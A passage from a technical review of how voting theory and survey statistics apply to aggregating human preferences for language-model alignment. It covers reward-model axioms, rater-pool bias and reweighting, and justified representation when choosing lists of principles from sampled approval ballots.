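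Liu and colleagues also consider populations in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response i has a weight λ_i, and a person builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The exponential bound still holds if the weights stay within fixed limits, but its constants depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

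They conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences. But under this model, the share of the whole population that prefers response i to response j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weights differ, the population's majorities contain no cycles, and a reward model can represent them perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a few people about many responses, and asking more people about the same responses would eventually remove them.

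The same applies to their result about Condorcet winners. With three labelers, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and with many labelers the rate approaches 1/n. When there is none, NLHF spreads its probability over several responses, which Liu and colleagues see as a benefit because they interpret it as preserving minority preferences. But when a cycle comes from sampling, the extra responses may be nobody's favourite, like c in the running example.

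A population can still have real cycles. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the resulting populations were cyclic. More labels would make such a cycle clearer.

### When the reward model has limited features

So far each response has had its own reward. Linear reward models can violate unanimity even with complete rankings. Ge and colleagues' counterexample has three responses with two features each, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. In the following version, ε is a very small number.

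| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 2 − ε | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 1 − ε | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −ε | ε/2 |

Suppose 60% of voters rank a > a′ > b > b′ > c′ > c and 40% rank c′ > c > b′ > b > a′ > a. Everyone prefers c′ to c. A linear reward can represent each group's ranking, for example with weights (1, 4) on the two features for the first group and (−1, 0) for the second.

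The Bradley–Terry fit has only two weights, and the comparisons between a, b and c, along with their copies, almost completely determine them. The best fit gives a weight of about 0.27 to the first feature and almost none to the second. Response c′ has slightly less of the first feature than c, so it gets a slightly lower reward even though every voter prefers it. That unanimous preference has almost no influence on the fit because c and c′ are so similar that any reasonable weights give them nearly equal rewards.

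Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for a broad class of convex loss functions, and that these also violate pairwise majority consistency. Replacing individual labels with majority votes restores majority consistency whenever a linear reward can represent the majority ranking. But they prove that no linear rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair can guarantee unanimity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that polynomial rewards of bounded degree, though more flexible than linear ones, still violate both axioms, although unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly.

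Ge and colleagues propose *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. This method fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing from the responses that some linear reward could place next and taking the one with the most majority wins. It also excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. They prove that the method satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency if each voter's ranking can be represented by a linear reward, and suggest estimating the necessary information from a sample.

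One label per pair is not enough for this method, because every pair then looks unanimous. If the labels form a cycle, no ranking satisfies them all, and the method returns nothing. With three labels per pair, a 55–45 split still looks unanimous 26% of the time. Real unanimity is harder to confirm, since even 300 agreeing labels show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1% of people disagree.

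Nasipuri and colleagues take another approach and measure how far a linear reward must bend to satisfy the axioms. They add an adjustment, called *slack*, to each response's reward:

r(x) = θ · φ(x) + ε_x,

where φ(x) is the list of x's features, θ contains the weights and ε_x is the slack. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous or majority preference holds by a margin of at least η. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops enough of the non-unanimous ones to break them. The resulting rewards satisfy unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

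The total slack provably stays bounded as the number of responses m grows, provided η shrinks like 1/m². This is a weak guarantee, because even a reward that ignores the text meets the bound. Setting every weight to zero and spacing the responses η apart in the desired order gives a total slack of η⌊m²/4⌋.

The larger practical problem is that slack is specific to particular responses and isn't available for new ones, so a developer can deploy only the linear part, which has no guarantee. Nasipuri and colleagues propose a second program that also penalises violations by the linear part. On the real-preference dataset *Machine Deliberation*, the second program had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. Like Ge and colleagues' method, their approach assumes that unanimous preferences never form a cycle. One label per pair can break this assumption and make the constraints impossible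 to satisfy.

Richer features can also increase prediction error. Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single reward can reproduce, and it tends to grow as the model distinguishes more responses and more preference cycles become visible. In their experiments on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

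### Changing the loss function

A developer can also try to choose a voting rule through the loss function. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design smooth losses intended to imitate Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule. For a label that prefers x to y, their Copeland loss is

−s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ²,

where Δ is the reward of x minus the reward of y. The S-shaped curve s levels off for large differences, so a label that the model already fits confidently has little further effect. The second term keeps the rewards finite.

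An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, minimising this loss gives the higher reward to the option that the majority prefers. The Bradley–Terry loss also does this for a single pair, but produces the Borda ranking when the same rewards have to fit many pairs. They also prove that a smoothed count of each option's wins approaches its Copeland count, but the fitted rewards determine these wins, and the proof does not connect them to the majorities among raters.

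In fact, the loss doesn't generally implement Copeland's rule. If a share w of raters prefers x to y, the average loss on the pair is

−(2w − 1)s(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ².

A unanimous preference therefore has ten times the weight of a 55–45 majority, whereas Copeland's rule would count them equally. When λ is very small and s is close to a step, minimising the loss maximises agreement with the raters across all pairs, which is Kemeny's criterion. When λ is large, the differences in reward are so small that s is nearly a straight line, and the fit ranks options by Borda score. With equally many labels on all pairs, the running example's winner therefore changes from a to b as λ increases. Copeland RLHF avoids this problem because it takes the majority vote before fitting.

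An and colleagues limit their claims to what the losses would achieve with the exact population win rates. With one label per pair, changing the loss may change how the fit resolves a cycle, but it cannot reveal whether the person who compared a with b belonged to the 55% or the 45%.

### Axioms in large random electorates

Voting theorists have also studied how often axioms fail as the number of voters grows, assuming that each voter ranks all the options. In Lirong Xia's model, an adversary chooses the voters' preferences and then random noise is added, so the results cover unfavourable cases without depending on one contrived set of preferences.

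*The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) compares Condorcet consistency with *participation*, which requires that nobody get a worse outcome by voting than by abstaining. For a fixed number of options and many rules, the worst-case probability of violating participation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of voters. The probability of satisfying Condorcet consistency can approach 1 exponentially fast, stay strictly between 0 and 1, or fall to 0, depending on the rule and the setting.

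The running example shows how it can fall to 0. If a random sample of people ranks all three options and Borda chooses the winner, the sample's Condorcet winner wins with these probabilities:

| Voters in the sample | Probability that Borda selects the sample's Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% |

With one voter, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner are both that voter's favourite. A larger sample almost always has *a* as its Condorcet winner and *b* as its Borda winner. Standard RLHF satisfies the data-level axiom with one label per pair for much the same reason, and the two rules conflict when there are more labels.

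Developers who switch to a Condorcet-consistent rule must accept violations of other axioms. One such axiom is *participation*, which requires that no group of voters gain by abstaining together. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) considers a large class of random electorates with n voters and groups of B voters, where B is at most √n. Any voting rule violates either Condorcet consistency or participation with probability at least proportional to B/√n. The same limit holds if *strategy-proofness*, which requires that nobody gain by misreporting their preferences, replaces participation. For a single voter, several common rules already achieve this rate, so another rule could reduce the probability of a violation by at most a constant factor. With the best possible rule, halving that probability takes four times as many voters.

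## What happens when the rater pool does not resemble the population?

The earlier sample sizes assume that raters are a random sample of the population. Suppose instead that recruiters find the smaller group in the running example easier to reach, so that the pool reverses the two groups' shares:

| | Population | Rater pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a > b > c | 55% | 45% |
| Rank b > c > a | 45% | 55% |
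| a's win rate against b | 55% | 45% |
| Average win rates of a, b, c | 0.55, 0.725, 0.225 | 0.45, 0.775, 0.275 |
| Condorcet winner | a | b |
| Borda winner | b | b |

The majority winner changes from a to b, while b stays the Borda winner with a larger lead. Collecting more labels makes it more likely that b will be mistaken for the population's majority winner. A single label from this pool favours a 45% of the time, but a majority of 101 labels favours a 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 labels less than 0.1% of the time.

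### How far the outcome can move

Write P(s) for the share of the population that holds ranking s, and Q(s) for the share of the pool. The *total variation distance* between them is

d = ½ Σ |Q(s) − P(s)|, summing over all rankings s.

In the example, d is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

A win rate in the pool differs from the same win rate in the population by at most d. Some rankings have a larger share in the pool than in the population, and others have a smaller one. The shares add up to 1 in both the pool and the population, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and each is d. The win rate of x against y is the combined share of all rankings that put x above y, so going from the population to the pool can raise it by at most the total excess and lower it by at most the total shortfall.

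The distance d is also the smallest share of the population's ballots that would have to change to produce the pool's profile. If the winner's margin of victory is larger than d, the pool has the same winner. This holds for any rule that depends only on the profile, including plurality and single transferable vote.

In the running example, the population's margins are 5% under majority rule and 8.75% under Borda. Both are below 10%, so the bound guarantees neither winner. The Borda winner stays the same anyway because this particular bias favours b.

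A collector can't observe the population's margin but can apply the same argument to the pool's margin. In the pool, b leads a by 0.325 in average win rate. Changing 1% of the ballots from b > c > a to a > c > b reduces that lead by 0.02, so the pool's Borda margin is 16.25%. A collector who knew that the pool was within 10% of the population could therefore be sure that b is the population's Borda winner, but not that a majority of the population prefers b to a, because that majority has a margin of only 5% in the pool.

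A skewed rater pool affects unanimity much less than majority, because if everyone in the population prefers x to y, so does everyone in any pool drawn from it. But a pool may agree on something that divides the population. Anonymity in distribution fails, because people who are easier to recruit have a better chance of affecting the outcome.

### Elections without a margin

*Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?* (Micha and Shah, 2020) studies what happens without a guaranteed margin. If 49 of 100 voters all report preferring a to b, b could still have the majority, because the other 51 may all prefer b.

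Their main theorem is about applying some scoring rule to k of n votes to predict the full ranking that a positional scoring rule would give for all n. Whenever one of n and k is odd and the other even, there are elections where this is impossible for Borda and every other scoring rule except plurality and veto. This holds however the collector chooses the k votes, even when k is n − 1.

For odd n, the proof uses an election with at least seven options, of which w, x, y and z matter:

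1. Half of the voters, leaving one aside, rank w > x > ... > y > z.
2. The other half rank the options in exactly the opposite order.
3. The remaining voter ranks w > y > ... > x > z.

The two halves cancel out, so the last voter decides that the full Borda ranking puts w above z and y above x. For a sample to put w above z, the voters from the first half plus the last voter must outnumber those from the second half. For it to put y above x, the second half plus the last voter must outnumber the first half. Both conditions hold only if the sample contains the last voter and equal numbers from each half, which makes k odd. If k is even, the sample always gets at least one of the two pairs wrong.

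These elections are decided by a single vote, and typical elections can be much easier to predict from a sample. In simulations with 1,000 voters and five options, Micha and Shah found that 30 random votes predicted the full ranking at least 98% of the time when voters' rankings clustered tightly around a common one, but less than 4% of the time when all rankings were equally likely. A clear margin therefore helps against sampling error as well as against a biased pool.

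Knowledge about the people who did not vote can also outweigh the sample. Suppose a quarter of a large electorate has voted, all for b, but the collector knows that each remaining person prefers a with probability p. If p is above two-thirds, the best prediction is still that a would win if everyone voted, because a's expected share of all votes, three-quarters of p, is more than half. Pollsters usually assume instead that people who don't answer resemble those who do.

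### What a large biased sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a survey average. Suppose n people out of a population of N respond, and let f = n/N. Let G be 1 for a person who prefers a to b and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 for a person who responds and 0 otherwise. The average of G among respondents, minus its average in the population, equals

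ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of G. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

The respondents' average is the population mean of R·G divided by the population mean of R. Subtracting the mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by the mean of R. R has mean f and standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ · σ · √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula, ρ · σ · √((1 − f)/f). The derivation assumes that the recorded answers are true, but nothing about how people came to respond.

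Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N. When people select themselves, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. Meng compares a biased sample with a simple random sample that has the same mean squared error. For a large population, the size of that random sample is approximately

f / ((1 − f) · ρ²), which equals σ² divided by the squared error.

If the running example describes a city of one million people with 10,000 raters, the ten-point error corresponds to a ρ of only −0.02. The 10,000 raters estimate a's win rate against b about as accurately as 25 randomly chosen people would. A million raters drawn from a larger population, with the same ten-point error, would be no more accurate. The biased pool is even worse at identifying the majority, because 25 randomly chosen people would show the correct majority 69% of the time, while the 10,000 raters would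 almost never do so.

Meng applies his result to the 2016 US presidential election. He supposes that all the polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and that Trump's supporters responded at a rate of 0.95% and everyone else at 1.05%. This sample would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Its margin of error would be about five percentage points, compared with the 0.06 points that its size suggests. Meng chose these response rates to match the ρ of about −0.005 in a large election survey.

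Selection bias matters less when the sample is small, because chance errors are larger. On an evenly split question, a bias of 2.5 percentage points equals the standard error of 400 independent labels. With CoVal's roughly 17 raters per prompt, the standard error is about 12 points, so chance is the main problem. When a reward model pools hundreds of thousands of labels, chance error shrinks and selection bias matters more.

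We cannot determine ρ from the labels alone, because everyone who gave a label has R = 1. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows that pairwise data limit which mixtures of preference groups could have produced them, but those limits apply only to the mixture among people who gave labels.

### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Researchers can measure the bias when an independent source later provides the true answer. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose.

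| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 per week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

In April 2021, a week of Delphi–Facebook responses was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. By May, the Census survey's effective sample size was also more than 99% below its number of respondents. The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, had 95% confidence intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access.

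Bias can affect some options more than others and so change their order. In March 2021, both large surveys also ranked the states poorly by vaccination rate, with rank correlations of about 0.3 with the official order. These correlations rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 in May. The error could be detected because vaccinations are officially recorded. Nobody counts how many people prefer one chatbot response to another, so a similar error in a preference dataset could go unnoticed.

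### Reweighting the pool

If a collector knows which groups are over-represented, weights can correct the imbalance. Suppose that in the running example everyone who ranks a first lives in the north and everyone else lives in the south. The usual method, called *post-stratification*, has four steps:

1. Find each group's share of the population, for example from a census. Here the north has 55% and the south 45%.
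2. Find each group's share of the pool, which is 45% for the north and 55% for the south.
3. Give each rater a weight equal to the population share divided by the pool share. Northerners get 55/45, or 1.22, and southerners get 45/55, or 0.82.
4. Count each label in proportion to its rater's weight.

The weighted win rate of a against b is 0.45 × 1.22 = 55%, so a is the majority winner again.

Inverse-probability weights, introduced earlier for unequal workloads, give the same ratio of northern to southern weights as before. Suppose the population has 100,000 people and the pool has 1,000. The pool includes 450 of the 55,000 northerners (0.82%) and 550 of the 45,000 southerners (1.22%), so each northern rater represents about 122 people and each southern rater about 82.

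Post-stratification needs only the groups' population shares, whereas inverse-probability weighting needs an estimate of each volunteer's chance of taking part. Meng warns that small errors in low probabilities can produce enormous weights, which let a few people dominate the result.

Unequal weights also reduce precision. If p and q are a group's shares of the population and the pool, the effective sample size is about

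n / Σ (p²/q), summing over the groups.

In the example, the effective sample size is n / 1.04, or about 96% of the raters. (The formula assumes that answers vary equally within each group. On a against b there would be no sampling error, because everyone in a region agrees.) The effective sample size shrinks quickly when a group is badly under-represented. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 1% of the pool, its members need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size falls to 55% of the raters.

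### What the weights assume

Reweighting removes the bias only if the population shares are accurate, every group has raters, and those raters represent the people in their group who did not take part.

When a group has no raters, the collector can only find a range for the population's win rate. If 12% of the population belongs to such a group and the rest prefer a to b by 55 to 45, a's true win rate could be anywhere from 48.4% to 60.4%. Collectors commonly ignore the missing group and rescale the other weights, which assumes that its members would split the same way as everyone else.

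The assumption about people who did not take part is harder to check. Suppose north and south have the same opinions, and in both regions people who prefer b are more likely to volunteer. Weighting by region then leaves a's win rate at 45%, however accurate the census. Bradley and colleagues report that the Census survey overestimated vaccination by more than ten points, even though it weighted its responses by age, sex, education, race and state. Delphi–Facebook didn't weight by education or race, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. This explains part of its error, but the Census result suggests that correcting that imbalance would not have been enough.

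### Small groups and missing pairs

A preference dataset needs raters from each group for every pair, while an ordinary poll needs them for only one question. The next table shows how often a group with 5% of the population would have no raters on a given pair, even if the collector assigned raters at random.

| Raters on the item | Dataset with about this number | Chance that the group has none |
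|---|---|---|
| 1 | HH | 95% |
| 4 | MultiPref | 81% |
| 10 | Community Alignment (shared prompts) | 60% |
| 17 | CoVal | 42% |

With 20 options and one label per rater, the collector would need about 161 labels on each of the 190 pairs, or over 30,000 in total, to be 95% sure of getting at least one label from the group on every pair. A single label is still a very poor estimate of a group's win rate.

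Even a diverse rater pool can leave groups unrepresented on individual prompts. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected 20 Malaysian participants to cover four ethnic groups (Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous) and a wide range of ages. They randomly assigned three participants to each prompt, so every prompt lacked raters from at least one ethnic group, and the missing group varied. This doesn't undermine the study's purpose, which was to test whether people accept several responses to the same prompt, not to estimate national preferences. But reweighting such data by ethnicity can't correct for a group missing from a prompt, because there are no labels from that group to weight.

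Researchers can fill gaps in the data with a statistical model. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 language models. They recruited from 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of about five to seven for each of the 378 pairs of models. Combining the three characteristics gives 96 narrower groups, and the study has too few comparisons to cover every pair in every narrower group even once.

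Their model gives each language model a general skill level and separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It shrinks the adjustments towards zero where data are scarce, then averages them, weighted by census shares. It can therefore produce an estimate for every group on every pair, but it assumes the adjustments are additive. This means it cannot represent a difference between older and younger Democrats that doesn't also exist between older and younger Republicans.

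The method also averages skills rather than win rates, which can change which option ranks higher. Suppose 80% of people choose y over x 62% of the time, while the other 20% choose x 95% of the time. Option x has the higher average skill in a Bradley–Terry model, but y wins 51% of all comparisons. A developer who wants the ranking to reflect the population's majorities should therefore convert the group estimates into win rates before averaging them.

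All three researchers work at Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. Census weights cannot correct for any difference between people who join such a platform and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

### Who gives the labels

Zhang and colleagues describe the raters behind several earlier preference datasets, including HH, as unrepresentative. Their own Community Alignment dataset includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full dataset is less balanced. For example, men make up 69% of its Indian raters. If men are about half of the population, weighting by gender would modestly reduce the effective number of Indian raters, to about 86% of the actual number.

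Arena releases much less information about its voters. According to Khalaf and colleagues, its public data identify groups of voters only by the language of their prompts. Nobody outside the company can weight these votes by age or education.

Whether an unbalanced pool matters depends on how much the groups disagree. If raters represent their own groups well, the error in the win rate of x against y is

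Σ (q − p) · w(x,y), summing over the groups,

where w(x,y) is the group's own win rate, and p and q are its shares of the population and the pool as before. This error is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group win rates. A pool whose composition is off by 20 points shifts a win rate by at most 2 points if no two groups differ by more than 10.

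Petrova and colleagues find that a language model's rank within an age group differs from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. A leaderboard with mostly young voters could therefore have a different winner. Ranks exaggerate small differences, though, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

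*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated it 44% higher than White participants did. These gaps don't necessarily produce different win rates, because a group that scores every response higher by the same amount still ranks the responses in the same order.

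On a divisive question, a slight imbalance in the rater pool can matter. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. Because the groups differ this much, replacing typical Malay respondents with typical East Malaysians in less than 2% of the sample would reverse the result.

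### Why weak predictors can still matter

Many studies find that demographics explain little of the disagreement between raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reviews earlier work in which text difficulty and individual raters' sensitivity explained more than demographics did, and in which differences between individuals often exceeded differences between groups. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers trained language models to predict individual raters' answers from their demographic attributes. The attributes helped mainly when a rater's combination of them was unique and therefore identified the rater, and the models learned little about how groups differ.

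An unrepresentative rater pool can reverse a majority even when group membership explains little of the variation in answers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examines how people label social media posts about US elections. The strongest demographic association was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, this means ideology explained about 7% of the variation (the square of V). But if two equally large groups had this association on an evenly split question, their answers would differ by 27 percentage points. A pool with 70% from one group instead of 50% would then be off by 5.4 points, enough to reverse a 55–45 majority.

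*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) shows the same contrast in labels of sexist tweets. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, which left 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. If White raters would label a tweet as sexist half of the time, Black raters would do so about 85% of the time. The composition of the pool hardly matters where nearly everyone agrees, but it does matter on borderline items, where a majority is easiest to reverse.

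Demographics have only weak effects on raters' preferences, which limits both the damage from having too many young or male raters and how much demographic weights can correct. Most disagreement is between people in the same demographic group, so a pool can match the census exactly and still attract an unusual part of every group. For example, values in Zhang and colleagues' survey varied widely within each country, so weighting by country cannot correct a pool that attracts mainly secular people in every country.

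### Allowing for an unknown mix

A developer who is unsure how to weight the groups can apply Khalaf and colleagues' robust lotteries to every mix of groups within a chosen total variation distance of the observed mix. The worst case then covers all these mixes and all possible opponents.

If the population can differ from the running example's 45–55 pool by up to 10 points, the share who rank a first can be anywhere from 35% to 55%. Always choosing b guarantees winning at least 45% of comparisons against any rival, while always choosing a guarantees only 35%. The robust lottery chooses a 25% of the time and b 75% of the time, which raises the guarantee to 46.25%. If the limit is 5 points or less, b never loses to another option under any permitted mix, so the lottery always selects b.

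On Arena data, the ordinary maximal lottery chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lottery that allowed for any mix of language groups spread its probability over four models. It had a higher win rate in the worst-served language group and a modestly lower one in the best-served groups. For the five most contested pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups favoured different models 42–47% of the time, although chance inflates these figures because these pairs are the most extreme of many.

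The method takes each group's own win rates as given, so it doesn't protect against unusual raters within a group. Khalaf and colleagues' formula for choosing the distance covers only chance variation in the mix of groups. With two groups, 1,000 raters and 95% confidence, it gives a distance of 13 points. Allowing for biased recruitment requires information from outside the dataset, such as a small random survey on a few of the same pairs. If 1,000 randomly chosen people compared a with b, the margin of error would be about 3 points, small enough to detect the ten-point error in the running example.

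## Can a sample guarantee that groups are represented when several options are chosen?

The rules so far return one winner, one ranking or one lottery, so a group that disagrees with the majority may get nothing it wants. Some decisions allow more than one answer. For example, a developer may need a list of principles for a language model to follow, and a public consultation may need a few statements that summarise what participants think.

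Choosing such a list by popularity gives the majority its advantage again. *Constitutional AI* trains a model on a written list of principles, and Anthropic drew the list from public input in a collective version. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the collective version involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern. People can also judge a list differently from its items. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), participants compared principles written by two methods. They had little preference between single principles, but preferred one method's complete lists on every measure.

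### Approval ballots and justified representation

On an *approval ballot*, each voter marks every option they find acceptable. The simplest way to choose a *committee* of k options is *approval voting*, which takes the k options with the most approvals. Aziz, Brill and colleagues point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) that if 51% of voters approve the same k options and the other 49% approve k different ones, none of the options the 49% approve are chosen.

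Their remedy is an axiom called *justified representation* (JR). If at least 1/k of the voters all approve the same option, at least one of them must approve something in the committee of k chosen options. A large group may need more than one such member, because the axiom still applies to the voters left after removing that member if they make up at least 1/k of the total. JR therefore requires that, for every unchosen option, fewer than 1/k of the voters approve it and approve nothing in the committee.

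Suppose a developer wants three principles. 60% of voters approve a, b and c, and the other 40% approve d and e. Approval voting selects a, b and c, which violates justified representation (JR) because the 40% are more than a third of voters but get none of the principles they approve. The committees {a, b, d} and {a, d, e} both satisfy JR, although the second gives the smaller group two of the three places.

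A stronger axiom, *EJR+*, guarantees larger groups more representation. If at least ℓ/k of the voters approve the same unchosen option, one of them must approve at least ℓ members of the committee. This still allows {a, d, e}, because 60% is less than the two-thirds needed for two places. The *Droop* versions of both axioms lower the threshold from at least ℓ/k of the voters to more than ℓ/(k + 1). Two places then require more than 50%, so Droop EJR+ rules out {a, d, e}. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, explain that the difference is greatest for small committees. With k = 1, ordinary JR applies only if all voters approve the same option, while the Droop version applies whenever a majority does.

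A committee that satisfies justified representation (JR) always exists, and a greedy rule finds one. The rule selects the option with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the remaining voters.

### How many ballots are enough

Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, asks how many randomly drawn voters a collector needs if each gives a full approval ballot. Kehne's bounds don't assume a margin of victory, as the earlier sample sizes for single winners did, because justified representation (JR) tolerates some error.

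Suppose the collector runs the greedy rule on sampled ballots. As long as some option would represent at least 1/k of all voters who so far have nothing, the collector only has to pick one that represents at least 1/(k + 1). After k such choices, at most 1/(k + 1) of the voters have nothing, which is too few to violate JR. If the process reaches a point where no option would add 1/k, JR already holds. Each choice can therefore fall short of the best one by

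1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1)).

A near-tie between two options does no harm, since either will do. By Hoeffding's inequality, the following numbers of ballots are enough for 100 options and a 5% chance of failure, with a fresh sample for each choice:

| Options chosen | Permitted shortfall per choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 points | 8,100 |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 89,000 |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.6 million |

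The same slack allows for some bias in recruitment. If a committee satisfies Droop JR in the rater pool, it satisfies ordinary JR in the population whenever the total variation distance between the pool and the population is below 1/(k(k + 1)). This limit is about 8 percentage points when three options are chosen and 0.9 points when ten are chosen.

Estimating shares to within about 1/k² takes on the order of k⁴ log m ballots, so k fresh samples take on the order of k⁵ log m in total. The samples must be fresh because each choice depends on the chance errors in the ballots used to make it.

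Kehne's main result is a rule that satisfies both JR and EJR+ and needs only about k⁴ log(m/δ) ballots, ignoring powers of log k. It uses *proportional approval voting* (PAV), which gives a committee 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j points for each voter who approves j of its members. The collector starts with the committee that scores best in a moderately large sample, then looks for improvements by swapping several members at once, then fewer, and finally one or two. There are many possible large swaps, but the collector looks only for those that bring large gains, which are easy to detect. The gains from small swaps are harder to detect, but there are fewer such swaps to compare, so each stage needs about k⁴ ballots.

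A more ambitious goal is to maximise *coverage*, the share of voters who approve at least one member of the committee. Coverage within 1/k² of the maximum guarantees JR. This is because if an unchosen option would add at least 1/k to coverage, the k members cover at most 1 − 1/k of the voters, so at least one of them is the only approved member for at most 1/k − 1/k² of the voters. Replacing that member with the unchosen option would raise coverage by at least 1/k². But Kehne proves that getting this close to the maximum takes on the order of k⁵ log m ballots. JR needs fewer ballots because it only requires that no single addition would help a large group, which a committee can satisfy with coverage well below the maximum.

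Kehne also proves that some elections require on the order of k³ ballots. In an example with k = 10, there are eleven options and each voter approves exactly one. One option has 10% of the voters, and the other ten have 9% each. The committee has to omit one option, and JR is violated only if that is the largest one. The collector's best strategy is to omit the option with the fewest approvals in the sample. A random choice would satisfy JR ten times out of eleven, and with 1,000 ballots the best strategy fails only 1% to 2% of the time. The k³ bound therefore applies to collectors who want a failure probability of order 1/k² or less. Nobody knows where between k³ and k⁴ the true requirement lies.

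Finding one option whose approval is within ε of the highest takes on the order of (1/ε²) · log(m/δ) ballots. JR therefore needs roughly as many ballots as choosing a single winner with a tolerance of 1/k², which is 11 percentage points for three options and 1 percentage point for ten. The number of ballots is small for short lists, even in elections too close for any sample to identify the most popular option, but large for long lists. A developer who protects only groups somewhat larger than 1/k, say 1.25/k, needs on the order of k² ballots.

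### Why no sample is enough for the Droop version

Eleven voters must choose two of three options, and each approves exactly one. Four approve a, four approve b and three approve c. The Droop version protects any group of more than 11/3 voters, so the committee must be {a, b}. Suppose a collector hears from ten of the eleven, chosen at random. With probability 8/11, the missing voter belongs to one of the groups of four. The collector then sees one group of four and two groups of three, and has to guess which of the smaller two is missing a member. That guess is wrong half the time, so the collector chooses the wrong committee about 36% of the time. Under ordinary JR, every committee would pass, because no group contains half of the voters.

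Kehne's general proof uses k + 1 groups, with k of them slightly above 1/(k + 1) of the population and one slightly below. For any sample size, the difference can be too small to detect, so the option to omit has to be guessed, and the guess is right only once in k + 1 times. With k = 1, this is the familiar problem of detecting a 50.1% majority. The Droop version removes the slack that made sampling work. It isn't unreasonable in itself, since Casey and Elkind show that it can always be satisfied when everyone gives a complete ballot.

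For the same reason, a sample of fixed size can't settle whether a *given* committee satisfies even ordinary JR, because the largest unrepresented group might be just above or just below 1/k. A developer can use a sample to find a list of principles that represents every large group, but might not be able to confirm that someone else's list does.

### What happened with real approvals

Kehne tested several rules on five participatory-budgeting elections from Warsaw and Amsterdam, in which residents approved local projects. He ignored the projects' costs and sampled 10 to 250 ballots at random. Rules with a proportionality guarantee succeeded with far fewer ballots than the theory requires; in one Warsaw election, where the task was to choose 12 of 53 projects, k⁴ alone is about 20,700. A sequential version of PAV, which has no such guarantee, often did as well as PAV itself. Maximising coverage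 did surprisingly badly on EJR+, in many cases worse than approval voting.

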